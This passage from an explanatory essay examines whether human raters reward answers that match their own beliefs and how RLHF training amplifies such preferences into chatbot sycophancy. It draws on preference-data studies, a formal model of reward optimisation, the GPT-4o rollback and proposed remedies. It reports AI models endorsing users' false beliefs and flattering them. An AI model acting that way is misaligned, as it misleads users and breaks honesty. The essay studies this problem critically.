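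Experiments can also exaggerate effects, because they show false stories to people who would not otherwise have read them. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a story might make trusting people 10 percentage points more likely to refuse the vaccine but have no effect on distrustful people, who have already decided. If an experimenter shows the story to everyone, 80 more people refuse, an average effect of 8 points. Outside the experiment, the story has 140 readers, of whom only 40 are trusting. Four of those 40 change their minds, so the average effect on readers is about 3 points.

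The experiment can also underestimate the effect on actual readers. If the story affects only distrustful people, because nobody else finds it credible, the experimenter records an average effect of 2 points. But 100 of the 140 readers are distrustful, so the average effect on readers is about 7 points.

| Who the story affects (by 10 points) | Average effect if everyone reads it | Average effect on actual readers |
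|---|---|---|
| Trusting people only | 8 points | 3 points |
| Distrustful people only | 2 points | 7 points |

Forced exposure therefore overstates the natural effect when a story's usual readers are already convinced, and understates it when they are unusually receptive. In the Facebook research, people's earlier intentions made no significant difference to the effect, which suggests neither error was large there. But those experiments randomized single headlines, and people who regularly seek out such stories may respond differently to a steady supply from a source they trust.

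### How much of the small-effect claim survives

The claim that false content has small effects is strongest for a single fabricated story. Reading one may make it seem a little more believable, but it will rarely change what someone does. The claim also holds fairly well for the total effect of flagged vaccine falsehoods on American Facebook users in early 2021. That result depended on few people seeing them, so it may not hold in countries where exposure is higher. It also may not hold for a chatbot that can answer each of a user's doubts in turn.

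The claim that false or misleading content has little effect on beliefs and behaviour is too strong as a generalisation. The evidence on misleading vaccine coverage and on the two Fox hosts suggests effects large enough to matter for public health. In both cases, many people saw the content, it came from outlets they used regularly, and it concerned a new danger about which few had settled opinions. These effects would probably not have surprised Klapper, who thought the media could produce change when the influences that usually hold opinions in place were missing.

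Altay and Mercier are right that a strong correlation between reading falsehoods and acting badly is only weak evidence that one causes the other, and that distrust would remain a problem if every false story disappeared. But even if the reading and the behaviour share a cause, as they argue, the content may also have an effect of its own, and the better studies of behaviour suggest that it sometimes does. The size of that effect is uncertain, especially over many years.

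The hospital story would therefore be most likely to affect Nora if it reached her before she decided about the vaccine, came from a source she trusted and made her think the vaccine could kill her. If she read it a week after refusing, it could hardly have caused her refusal, but it might still affect her decision when the clinic offers her son a vaccine.

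## Whether raters reward answers they already agree with

If Nora takes a job comparing AI answers, her distrust of doctors could affect strangers who use the AI. The argument is that people favour content that fits their priors, and raters are choosing between pieces of content when they pick the better of two AI answers. Preference data, the record of those choices, would therefore reward agreement with whatever the raters believe.

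Research on news audiences supports the idea that readers prefer content they agree with, with some exceptions. But a rater's situation differs from a reader's, and only some of the reasons for that preference apply to raters.

### From readers to raters

Raters read both answers before choosing one, unlike readers who choose a page before reading it. A taste for confirmation therefore gives a rater less reason to choose the answer she agrees with, because she has already had the pleasure of reading it. A rater paid to judge answers to a stranger's question also has no decision of her own to defend and no friends watching, so the motives to justify a decision or express a belief should matter less. They may not disappear, though, since a rater who knows that her choices will help train a chatbot might pick the answer she wants millions of people to hear.

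Because of the trust motive, a rater who wants only to be accurate will still pick the answer that fits what she already believes, just as the readers in the earlier example trusted sources that agreed with them. If 70 of 100 raters sincerely held the same false belief and judged only by accuracy, 70 of their 100 choices would favour the false answer.

All this is an inference from studies of news audiences, and it needs testing on raters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly conjectures that an egocentric bias might lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs and worldviews.

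The inference could fail if raters defer to the AI. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people diagnosed a medical complaint and then received an AI system's opinion. They became more confident when it confirmed their diagnosis, but many dropped theirs when it suggested another. A rater who sees two AI answers that both contradict her might also change her mind. But when the answers contradict each other, she can't defer to both, and her own belief is an obvious way to choose between them.

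### Three things that "agreement" can mean

An answer can match the user's stated view, match the rater's own view, or be right. People call all three agreement, but a rater who rewards one may not reward the others.

Suppose that the vaccine is in fact safe and the hospital hid nothing. A user asks a chatbot about the vaccine, and a rater must choose between an answer that calls it safe and an answer that calls it dangerous. The choice depends on what the rater rewards and, in some cases, on what the user said:

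| What the user says | Rater who rewards agreement with the user | Nora, if she rewards agreement with herself | Well-informed rater who rewards accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's safe" | Safe | Dangerous | Safe |
| "I think it's dangerous" | Dangerous | Dangerous | Safe |
| States no view | No preference | Dangerous | Safe |

Self-agreement is Nora's preference for the answer that matches her own belief, whatever the user said. If the user shares her fear, we can't tell self-agreement from a preference for pleasing the user, but we can if the user disagrees with her or states no view. A rater can also show self-agreement while following the instructions. If she tries to reward accuracy but is wrong about the facts, she will make the same choices as a rater who likes to see her opinions repeated.

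To tell whether a rater preferred an answer because it was true, because it agreed with the user or because it agreed with the rater, researchers need to know what is true and what the user and the rater each think. Preference data rarely include the rater's opinion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that researchers can typically see the user's request, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. They may not even know which choices came from the same rater. Most research has therefore focused on agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), for example, defines agreement as endorsement of the user's stance.

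### The first evidence from preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs of such a preference in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the part of the data about helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices, using the model

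P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they don't differ. The weight α measures how much raters favour that feature, and the function σ converts the total into a probability. The model predicted 71.3 per cent of choices in pairs outside its training data, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data.

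Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs and was otherwise equal would be chosen at most about 56% of the time. Raters also favoured truthful answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists further preferences that other researchers have found, including for longer answers and for an assertive tone, which makes answers seem more factual than they are.

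In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote requests in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of answers, one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that the AI model Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The preference model used to train Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, and for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer above the correction 45 per cent of the time.

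These workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes. Some mistakes could have come from workers favoring answers that matched their own beliefs. A misconception that seems plausible to an AI model is probably one that many people share, and a worker who shares it will think the correction is wrong. But the workers may also have had no opinion until a well-written falsehood persuaded them. The researchers picked each agreeable answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. They didn't ask the workers what they believed beforehand, so both explanations remain possible.

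### Three sets of preferences compared

An answer that agrees with a user may be correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. It defines inappropriate agreement as endorsing a claim when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

The researchers analysed three datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two answers, usually from different AI models. For HH-RLHF, crowd workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. For Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, people in five countries chose among four answers. After discarding conversations in which the user made no claim, the researchers had 41,783 graded instances.

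An AI grader first judged whether each of the user's claims was valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or something else. It then scored each answer's agreeability from 0, for a strong challenge to the user, to 6, for explicit validation. The main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
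|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred answers contained inappropriate agreement more often than rejected ones by only 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points, respectively. They also challenged users who were right less often, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points. So part of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of unwarranted contradiction.

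The datasets differ most when the user is wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

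Chatbot Arena's voters are its users, so an answer that endorses the user's moral judgement usually endorses the voter's own. The gap there was 23.4 points, compared with only 3.4 points among crowd workers playing the part of a user, who have less at stake in the claims they judge. We would expect this pattern if people mainly reward agreement with themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the more general explanation that each project asks its raters for a different kind of judgement. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment rater may think more about values.

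Neither explanation is certain, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them. Some categories may also be small, since the researchers reported every category with more than 100 pairs. With about 100 pairs, chance alone could move the gap by about 15 points in either direction.

Users' openness to criticism also made a difference. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 points when users made valid claims and seemed to want validation, but −3.5 points when they made invalid claims and invited criticism. In the second case they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, so some people who invite criticism apparently do want it. High stakes had no consistent effect. The gap rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

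The gap in Community Alignment also varies by type of claim, despite its small average. Among American raters, it was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims, but −14.2 for contested claims that users made about themselves. These figures come from only 375 and 267 pairs, or about 125 and 89 choices, since each choice among four answers produces three pairs. The gap was just 0.7 points in the English part of the data, so language doesn't explain the small average.

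The results depend on the AI grader. In a check against human judgements of 299 answers, its verdict matched the majority's on 92 per cent. In all 24 errors, it flagged an answer for inappropriate agreement when most people did not. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other AI graders, preferred answers were again more agreeable on average in all three datasets. But any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether the answers tied, only 54 to 61 per cent of the time. If those disagreements are random errors, they will have made the preference look weaker than it is.

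The gaps also aren't adjusted for other features, which Sharma and colleagues tried to hold equal. If the better of two models is also the more agreeable one, voters who care only about quality will seem to reward agreement.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. That seems right on average, but they add that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement for good reasons and the model may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general.

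### Agreement without human raters

This pressure could also come from AI models, which developers use as judges to score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write criteria for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria required it. Under the criteria for social harmony, the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

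The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that either emphasized a value or favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models whose judges emphasized a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for models whose judges favoured the opposite. Emphasizing the value produced the higher rate for all 20 values, by an average of 2.95 points, and the largest gap was 6 points, for supportiveness. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.9 per cent of cases, so about two thirds of the difference came from emphasizing the values and one third from favouring their opposites.

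The team had searched for values that would make a judge favour sycophantic answers. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that badly worded criteria can produce sycophancy in a small model, but not how often they do so in practice.

A larger effect came from information about the user. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages that each tempted the model to endorse a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. All 14 models agreed more, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Other additions had smaller effects:

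| Added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of this user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of this user, then a long conversation in keeping with it | +3.53 |
| Profile of this user, then a long conversation about science and coding | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with personal content, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long conversation about science and coding only | −1.45 |

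A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were probably responding to what the user's own profile implied about their views. The users were synthetic, with more consistent and obvious preferences than real people have, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the effects are probably smaller in ordinary use.

The profile takes effect after training, when no rater is involved. It may work because human feedback trained the models to please users, but the experiment can't show that. It does show that we can't infer how much raters reward agreement from how much a finished chatbot agrees with its users.

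### Evidence about raters' own opinions

Research on other kinds of labelling gives some reason to expect that raters favour answers they already agree with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that people's beliefs and identities influence which language they label as toxic. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) describes a study in which people judged AI text to be more objective when it matched their politics. Neither finding is about people choosing between two answers to a user's question.

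*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers asked 1,000 people in Britain for their opinions on one of five topics, such as whether space exploration is worth the money or whether the rich should pay more tax. Each person then spent three to five minutes discussing the topic with an AI assistant, which the researchers had randomly instructed to argue one side or the other.

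People rated assistants that shared their opinion as more competent, more trustworthy and more satisfying. The more they favoured a proposal beforehand, the more competent they found an assistant that argued for it (correlation of 0.23) and the less competent they found one that argued against it (−0.20). For trust, the correlations were 0.29 and −0.24. Because the researchers measured opinions first and assigned the assistant's side at random, the assistants can't have created this pattern by persuading people. But prior opinions account for only about 4 to 8 per cent of the variation in these ratings.

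People also described assistants that agreed with them as more persuasive, yet changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Some of that change may be regression to the mean, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which looks like persuasion if the assistant took the other side. Still, if raters reward the answer that feels more convincing, they may give little credit to the one that taught them something.

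Eder and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between two answers, and their topics were mostly matters of values. The participants also both talked with the assistant and rated it. They could tell it what they thought, so their ratings may reflect pleasure at being agreed with as well as a belief that the assistant was right.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 AI models and asked more than 10,000 Americans, who had not taken part in the conversations, to judge the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so people's politics affected their judgements but did not fully determine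 them.

In the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports how the same people rated the quality of the answers. Republicans rated answers with a Republican slant higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats did the same for answers with a Democratic slant, as self-agreement predicts. But all three groups rated answers without a slant much higher than slanted ones. Similarly, in Chopra and colleagues' newsletter experiment, slant towards readers' own side did not clearly attract them.

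When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and trusted them more. This reduces the concern that people may call some answers neutral only because they fail to notice slant that matches their own views. On political questions, raters don't seem to want an AI system that simply takes their side.

This may not hold for questions of fact. The study focused on disputes like the death penalty, where a balanced answer is possible and often appropriate. If Nora compares "the vaccine is safe" with "experts disagree", a preference for balance will lead her to reward the wrong answer. Hall and his co-authors planned to study topics where the facts are clear, and Hall suggested that people might see even a plain statement of facts as biased.

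### How little of this measures self-agreement

None of these researchers asked raters what they believed about a factual claim and then had them choose between a true answer and a false one. Sharma and colleagues and the Meta team measured agreement with the user. Eder and colleagues measured people's opinions but had them rate a single assistant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall knew people's party affiliations, which only roughly indicate their beliefs about a particular question.

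An experiment could fill this gap. Researchers would ask raters about a claim several weeks in advance, then show them the same two answers to a request from a user who either believes the claim or doubts it. Suppose the claim is false, and raters choose the false answer this often (invented numbers):

| | User doubts the claim | User believes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater doubts the claim** | 10% | 16% |
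| **Rater believes the claim** | 40% | 46% |

The user's belief adds 6 points to the false answer's share, and the rater's own belief adds 30. But if all raters judged answers to their own questions, as in Chatbot Arena, researchers would see only the 10 per cent and 46 per cent figures. They might attribute the whole 36-point difference to raters' wish to hear their stated views repeated, even though most of it came from raters' honest mistakes about the facts.

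Requests from users who disagree with the rater would be the most informative. If a user says that the vaccine seems safe and Nora still prefers the answer about hidden deaths, she can't be trying to please the user.

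## How training amplifies a preference for agreement, and what prevents it

One choice by Nora has almost no influence on a chatbot. But when developers train a chatbot on many thousands of such choices, and raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot can develop a strong habit of agreeing. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens.

### From choices to rewards

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either endorse it or correct it. Let x be the user's request and y an answer, and let A(x, y) be 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(x, y). Developers commonly fit these scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

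P(y chosen over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

P is the probability that a rater picks y over another answer y′, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts a difference in reward into a probability. Solving the equation for the difference in reward gives ln(P/(1 − P)).

If raters chose the endorsing answer over the correcting one in 60 per cent of pairs, the reward model would score endorsement higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

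### From rewards to behaviour

Next, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high rewards without straying too far from the base model, which is the chatbot before this stage. In the ideal case, the result is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y, and π(y | x) is the probability after training. The number β measures how strongly the developer optimizes for reward, and Z, the base model's average of e^(βr), makes the probabilities add up to 1.

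Suppose the base model endorses the false belief 30 per cent of the time, every endorsing answer has a reward of 0.41 and every correction has a reward of 0. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of endorsing answers by 1.5, so the chatbot endorses the belief 0.45/(0.45 + 0.7), or 39 per cent, of the time. At β = 5, training multiplies their weight by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the chatbot endorses the belief about 76 per cent of the time, which is more often than the raters did.

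Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The change in the rate of endorsement is

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers. It is positive when endorsing answers tend to have higher values of e^(βr) than corrections do. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.105 and Z is 1.15, which gives a rise of 9 percentage points.

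The effect of training also depends on the base model, through the factor 0.3 × 0.7. If the base model almost never endorses the belief, training has little to amplify. A base model that endorsed it 1 per cent of the time would reach only 7 per cent at β = 5, though that is still a sevenfold increase.

A developer can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers and the user sees the one with the highest reward. The change in endorsement is then

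N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. In the example every endorsing answer outranks every correction, so the user sees a correction only if all N answers are corrections. The chance of endorsement is 1 − 0.7ᴺ, which is 51 per cent for two answers and 94 per cent for eight. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so the result would be the same if raters had chosen endorsement in 51 per cent of pairs instead of 60. In practice, some corrections would outrank some endorsements, which would weaken the effect.

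### How to measure the raters' bias

Real answers differ in quality, so raters may prefer some endorsing answers to a correction and reject others. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic. It covers pairs that contain one endorsing answer and one correcting answer, since only these can separate the two groups' rewards:

B(x) = the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over mixed pairs

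P is now the probability that raters choose the endorsing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly, B equals the average reward for endorsing minus the average reward for correcting. When B is positive, gentle training makes the chatbot endorse the belief more often.

B can be negative even when endorsement usually wins. Suppose 90 per cent of the endorsing answers are reasonable in tone and beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent are absurd and win 1 per cent of the time. Endorsement wins 54 per cent of mixed pairs overall, but B is about −0.09 because the absurd answers lose so heavily. Very gentle training, with β below about 0.1, would slightly reduce endorsement. At β = 1, the absurd answers have nearly disappeared, the reasonable ones have gained, and endorsement has risen from 30 to 37 per cent. B can also be positive while strong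 training reduces endorsement, if a few excellent corrections receive very high rewards. The sign of B therefore reliably predicts whether endorsement will rise or fall only when training is gentle.

The Bradley–Terry model may also fit the raters badly, because it gives each answer a single score even when raters disagree about it for different reasons. Endorsement is still sure to earn the higher average reward if B is large compared with the model's errors. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, a B of 0.41 is enough as long as the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 4 percentage points on average.

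### Who shares the error

The 60 per cent could come from raters who share the user's mistake. Suppose half of them do and choose the endorsing answer 85 per cent of the time, while the others choose it 35 per cent of the time, perhaps because it sounds kinder. The average is 60 per cent. If only 20 per cent of raters share the mistake, the average falls to 45 per cent, and the same training now makes the chatbot more accurate:

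| Raters who share the error | Endorsing answer chosen | Reward gap | Endorsement at β = 1 | Endorsement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | −0.20 | 26% | 14% |
| 30% | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 76% |
| 70% | 70% | +0.85 | 50% | 97% |
| 100% | 85% | +1.73 | 71% | over 99% |

Strong training makes the chatbot's behaviour very sensitive to who the raters are. The raters' choices differ by 15 points between the first and third rows, while the chatbot's behaviour at β = 5 differs by 62 points.

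The last row describes people rating answers to their own requests, since everyone who states a false belief and then judges the reply shares the error. Shapira and colleagues conjecture for this reason that chatbots become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own requests than when independent raters do. If self-agreement is a large part of the bias, having different people write the requests and rate the answers should weaken it.

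They did not test the conjecture. It fits the gap that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found between Chatbot Arena's voters and crowd workers on mistaken moral claims, though the gap has other possible explanations. Researchers could test it directly by having authors and strangers rate the same pairs of answers, then training a reward model on each set of ratings. Authors might also choose endorsement because they enjoy being told they are right, so the test should include strangers who hold the same belief. If those strangers choose endorsement as often as the authors do, a shared error is enough to explain the bias.

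### Testing real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour answers that endorse the user's view. They took questions from collections such as TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and added a user who holds a mistaken belief. In one request, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges an answer the AI has already given.

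For each request, the researchers instructed an AI model to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons. For roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the requests, the endorsing answers earned a higher average reward than the correcting ones. This share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

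The researchers then used best-of-N selection with a separate chatbot. Choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic where the reward favoured endorsement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. A version of the chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it.

These reward models therefore favoured the truthful answer on most requests. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is also uncertain, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions. The endorsing answers may have sounded warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that style. A few requests contain no real misconception, such as one where the user guesses the AI's favourite colour. The test also cannot distinguish self-agreement from a tendency to please.

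### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

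People who click a thumbs-up are rating the reply to their own message, which is the arrangement that would be risky if the conjecture is right. The case is suggestive but does not test the conjecture, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment is only that each change may have contributed. Users may also have clicked thumbs-up because they liked the reply's warmth, regardless of what they believed.

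The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. If users' approval pushed the model towards flattery, their approval can't reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model because of the users' response. Its published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy.

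OpenAI began the full rollback on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even when users rate the model well. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training and the model's standing instructions. It reported there that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, even a small shift in how often the model endorses false beliefs would affect many conversations.

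The problem has persisted since that update. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London, whose researchers challenged 15 AI models on climate questions the models had answered correctly. Every model changed some of its answers, and about eight in ten of those changes came when the researchers first disagreed, before they had claimed any expertise or invented any evidence. Such tests can't show whether raters' preferences caused the behaviour.

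### Three causes, and which remedies address them

Training may reward endorsement because raters share the user's error or want to please the user. A third cause, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised about datasets full of valid claims, requires no rater bias. Suppose users are right in 80 per cent of requests and raters always choose the accurate answer. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will learn only that the agreeing answer wins 80 per cent of the time, and will give agreement an extra reward of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. When a user is wrong, that bonus would raise endorsement from 30 to 63 per cent at β = 1. Real reward models can partly distinguish true claims from false ones, so the effect should be smaller.

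Each remedy works on some of these causes:

| Remedy | Raters share the error | Raters want to please the user | Reward model confuses agreement with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent or more varied raters | Helps if fewer raters than users share it | Helps somewhat | Little effect |
| Evidence and checking tools | Helps if the sources are good | Little effect | Little effect |
| Pay for accuracy | Little effect unless raters check more | Helps | Little effect |
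| Balancing data by validity | Little effect | Little effect | Helps |
| Agreement penalty | Helps if the developer knows the belief is false | Helps | Helps |
| Written rules or AI judges | Depends on what the judge believes | Depends on the rules | Helps if the judge scores every answer itself |

### Choosing different raters

Independent raters are most useful for false beliefs that are common among the people who ask about them but rare among everyone else. If 70 per cent of the public share an error, independent raters will reward it nearly as much as users do. A chatbot trained on their ratings may become less sycophantic and still spread the error.

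More raters won't help if they have the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about stress at work, which they suspect may shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. Averaging removes random errors but leaves the shared shift in place. They propose ways to look for such shifts but have not yet measured any.

Majority voting can make a shared bias worse. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the endorsing answer, a majority of a five-person panel will choose it 68 per cent of the time. At β = 5, training the reward model on panel verdicts instead of individual ratings would raise endorsement from about 76 per cent to 95. Voting helps for the same reason when most raters are right.

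Recruiting more varied raters is a better idea than simply recruiting more of them, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters because the dataset designed to capture diverse values showed the weakest preference for agreement. They analysed choices that raters had already made and did not train a model on the result.

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a training method for personal advice that uses simulated judgments. When a user describes a conflict, an AI model lists the other people it affects and judges whether each could accept a reply. If a user wants AI to write his reviews of conference papers, those people include the papers' authors. Training then favours replies that everyone could accept over ones that someone would reject.

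This reduced endorsement of plans to harm somebody from 34.4 to 3.4 per cent. In disputes where online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, the trained model sided with the user 34.1 per cent of the time, down from 75.0 per cent. When both parties to a dispute told their side separately, it cleared both in 26.6 per cent of cases, down from 62.9 per cent.

A model can also do well on such tests by criticizing everyone, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separately measure how often it blames users who did nothing wrong. As a side effect, the training led some models to reply as if they were one of the people in the dispute and describe their own hurt feelings, which took a further round of training to fix. The method is also less suited to questions of fact. A simulated doctor and a simulated vaccine sceptic could veto each other's answers without helping to establish whether the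 vaccine is safe.

### Helping raters to be accurate

Evidence and checking tools address honest mistakes directly. In the worked example, where half the raters share the error, reducing how often those raters choose endorsement from 85 to 65 per cent would be enough to remove the tilt. The crowd workers in the experiment by Sharma's team had no internet access, so raters with better means of checking would probably make fewer mistakes.

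The tools could also do harm, as online searches did in experiments by Aslett's team. Giving raters a selection of reliable sources would be safer, but the developer's choice of sources would then matter as much as the raters' beliefs, and a mistake in that choice would affect every rater.

Paying raters for accuracy gives them a reason not to choose an answer just because they enjoy it or because it flatters the user. It does much less to correct sincere mistakes, as is also the case when news readers are paid for accuracy. Developers also have to know which answers are correct before they can pay for them. They could mix in some questions with known answers, but raters may learn to recognize these and take less care with the rest.

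The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids the need for known answers. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. The payment for an answer is

ln(share who gave it / share that respondents predicted)

with a further payment for accurate predictions. If 40 per cent say that a claim is false when the group had expected 25 per cent to, that answer earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The more popular answer, which 60 per cent gave and the group had expected from 75 per cent, earns −0.22.

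Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, applied this to an AI model instead of human raters. They had the model answer the same true-or-false question many times, treated its answers as the respondents, and used the payments as rewards in training. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from the user 4 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. The improvement disappeared when the researchers dropped the reward for predictions.

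The method uses much more computing power than the alternatives. It also rewards the model for reporting its beliefs, which may be wrong, and human raters would pose the same problem.

### Correcting the data

If a reward model has learned to favor agreement because users are usually right, the developer can change the mix of true and false claims in the training data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking how many claims in the data are valid and giving more weight to cases where raters should correct the user, though they have not trained a model this way. In the example with accurate raters, an equal mix of true and false claims would remove the bonus for agreement.

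Whoever decides which claims in the data are valid has priors too. If that person shares the raters' error, they will label the false belief valid, and the developer will end up rewarding agreement with it. There is another risk if the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones. If most users are right, removing the bonus for agreement will make the chatbot contradict some of them for no reason.

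A related approach trains the chatbot on examples where the user's opinion has nothing to do with the right answer. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an experiment by Jerry Wei and colleagues in which this training reduced sycophancy by an average of 20 per cent on one set of questions, but the reduction didn't extend to questions about philosophy and politics. In the true-or-false test by Mytsyk and colleagues, this approach did about as well as their own method.

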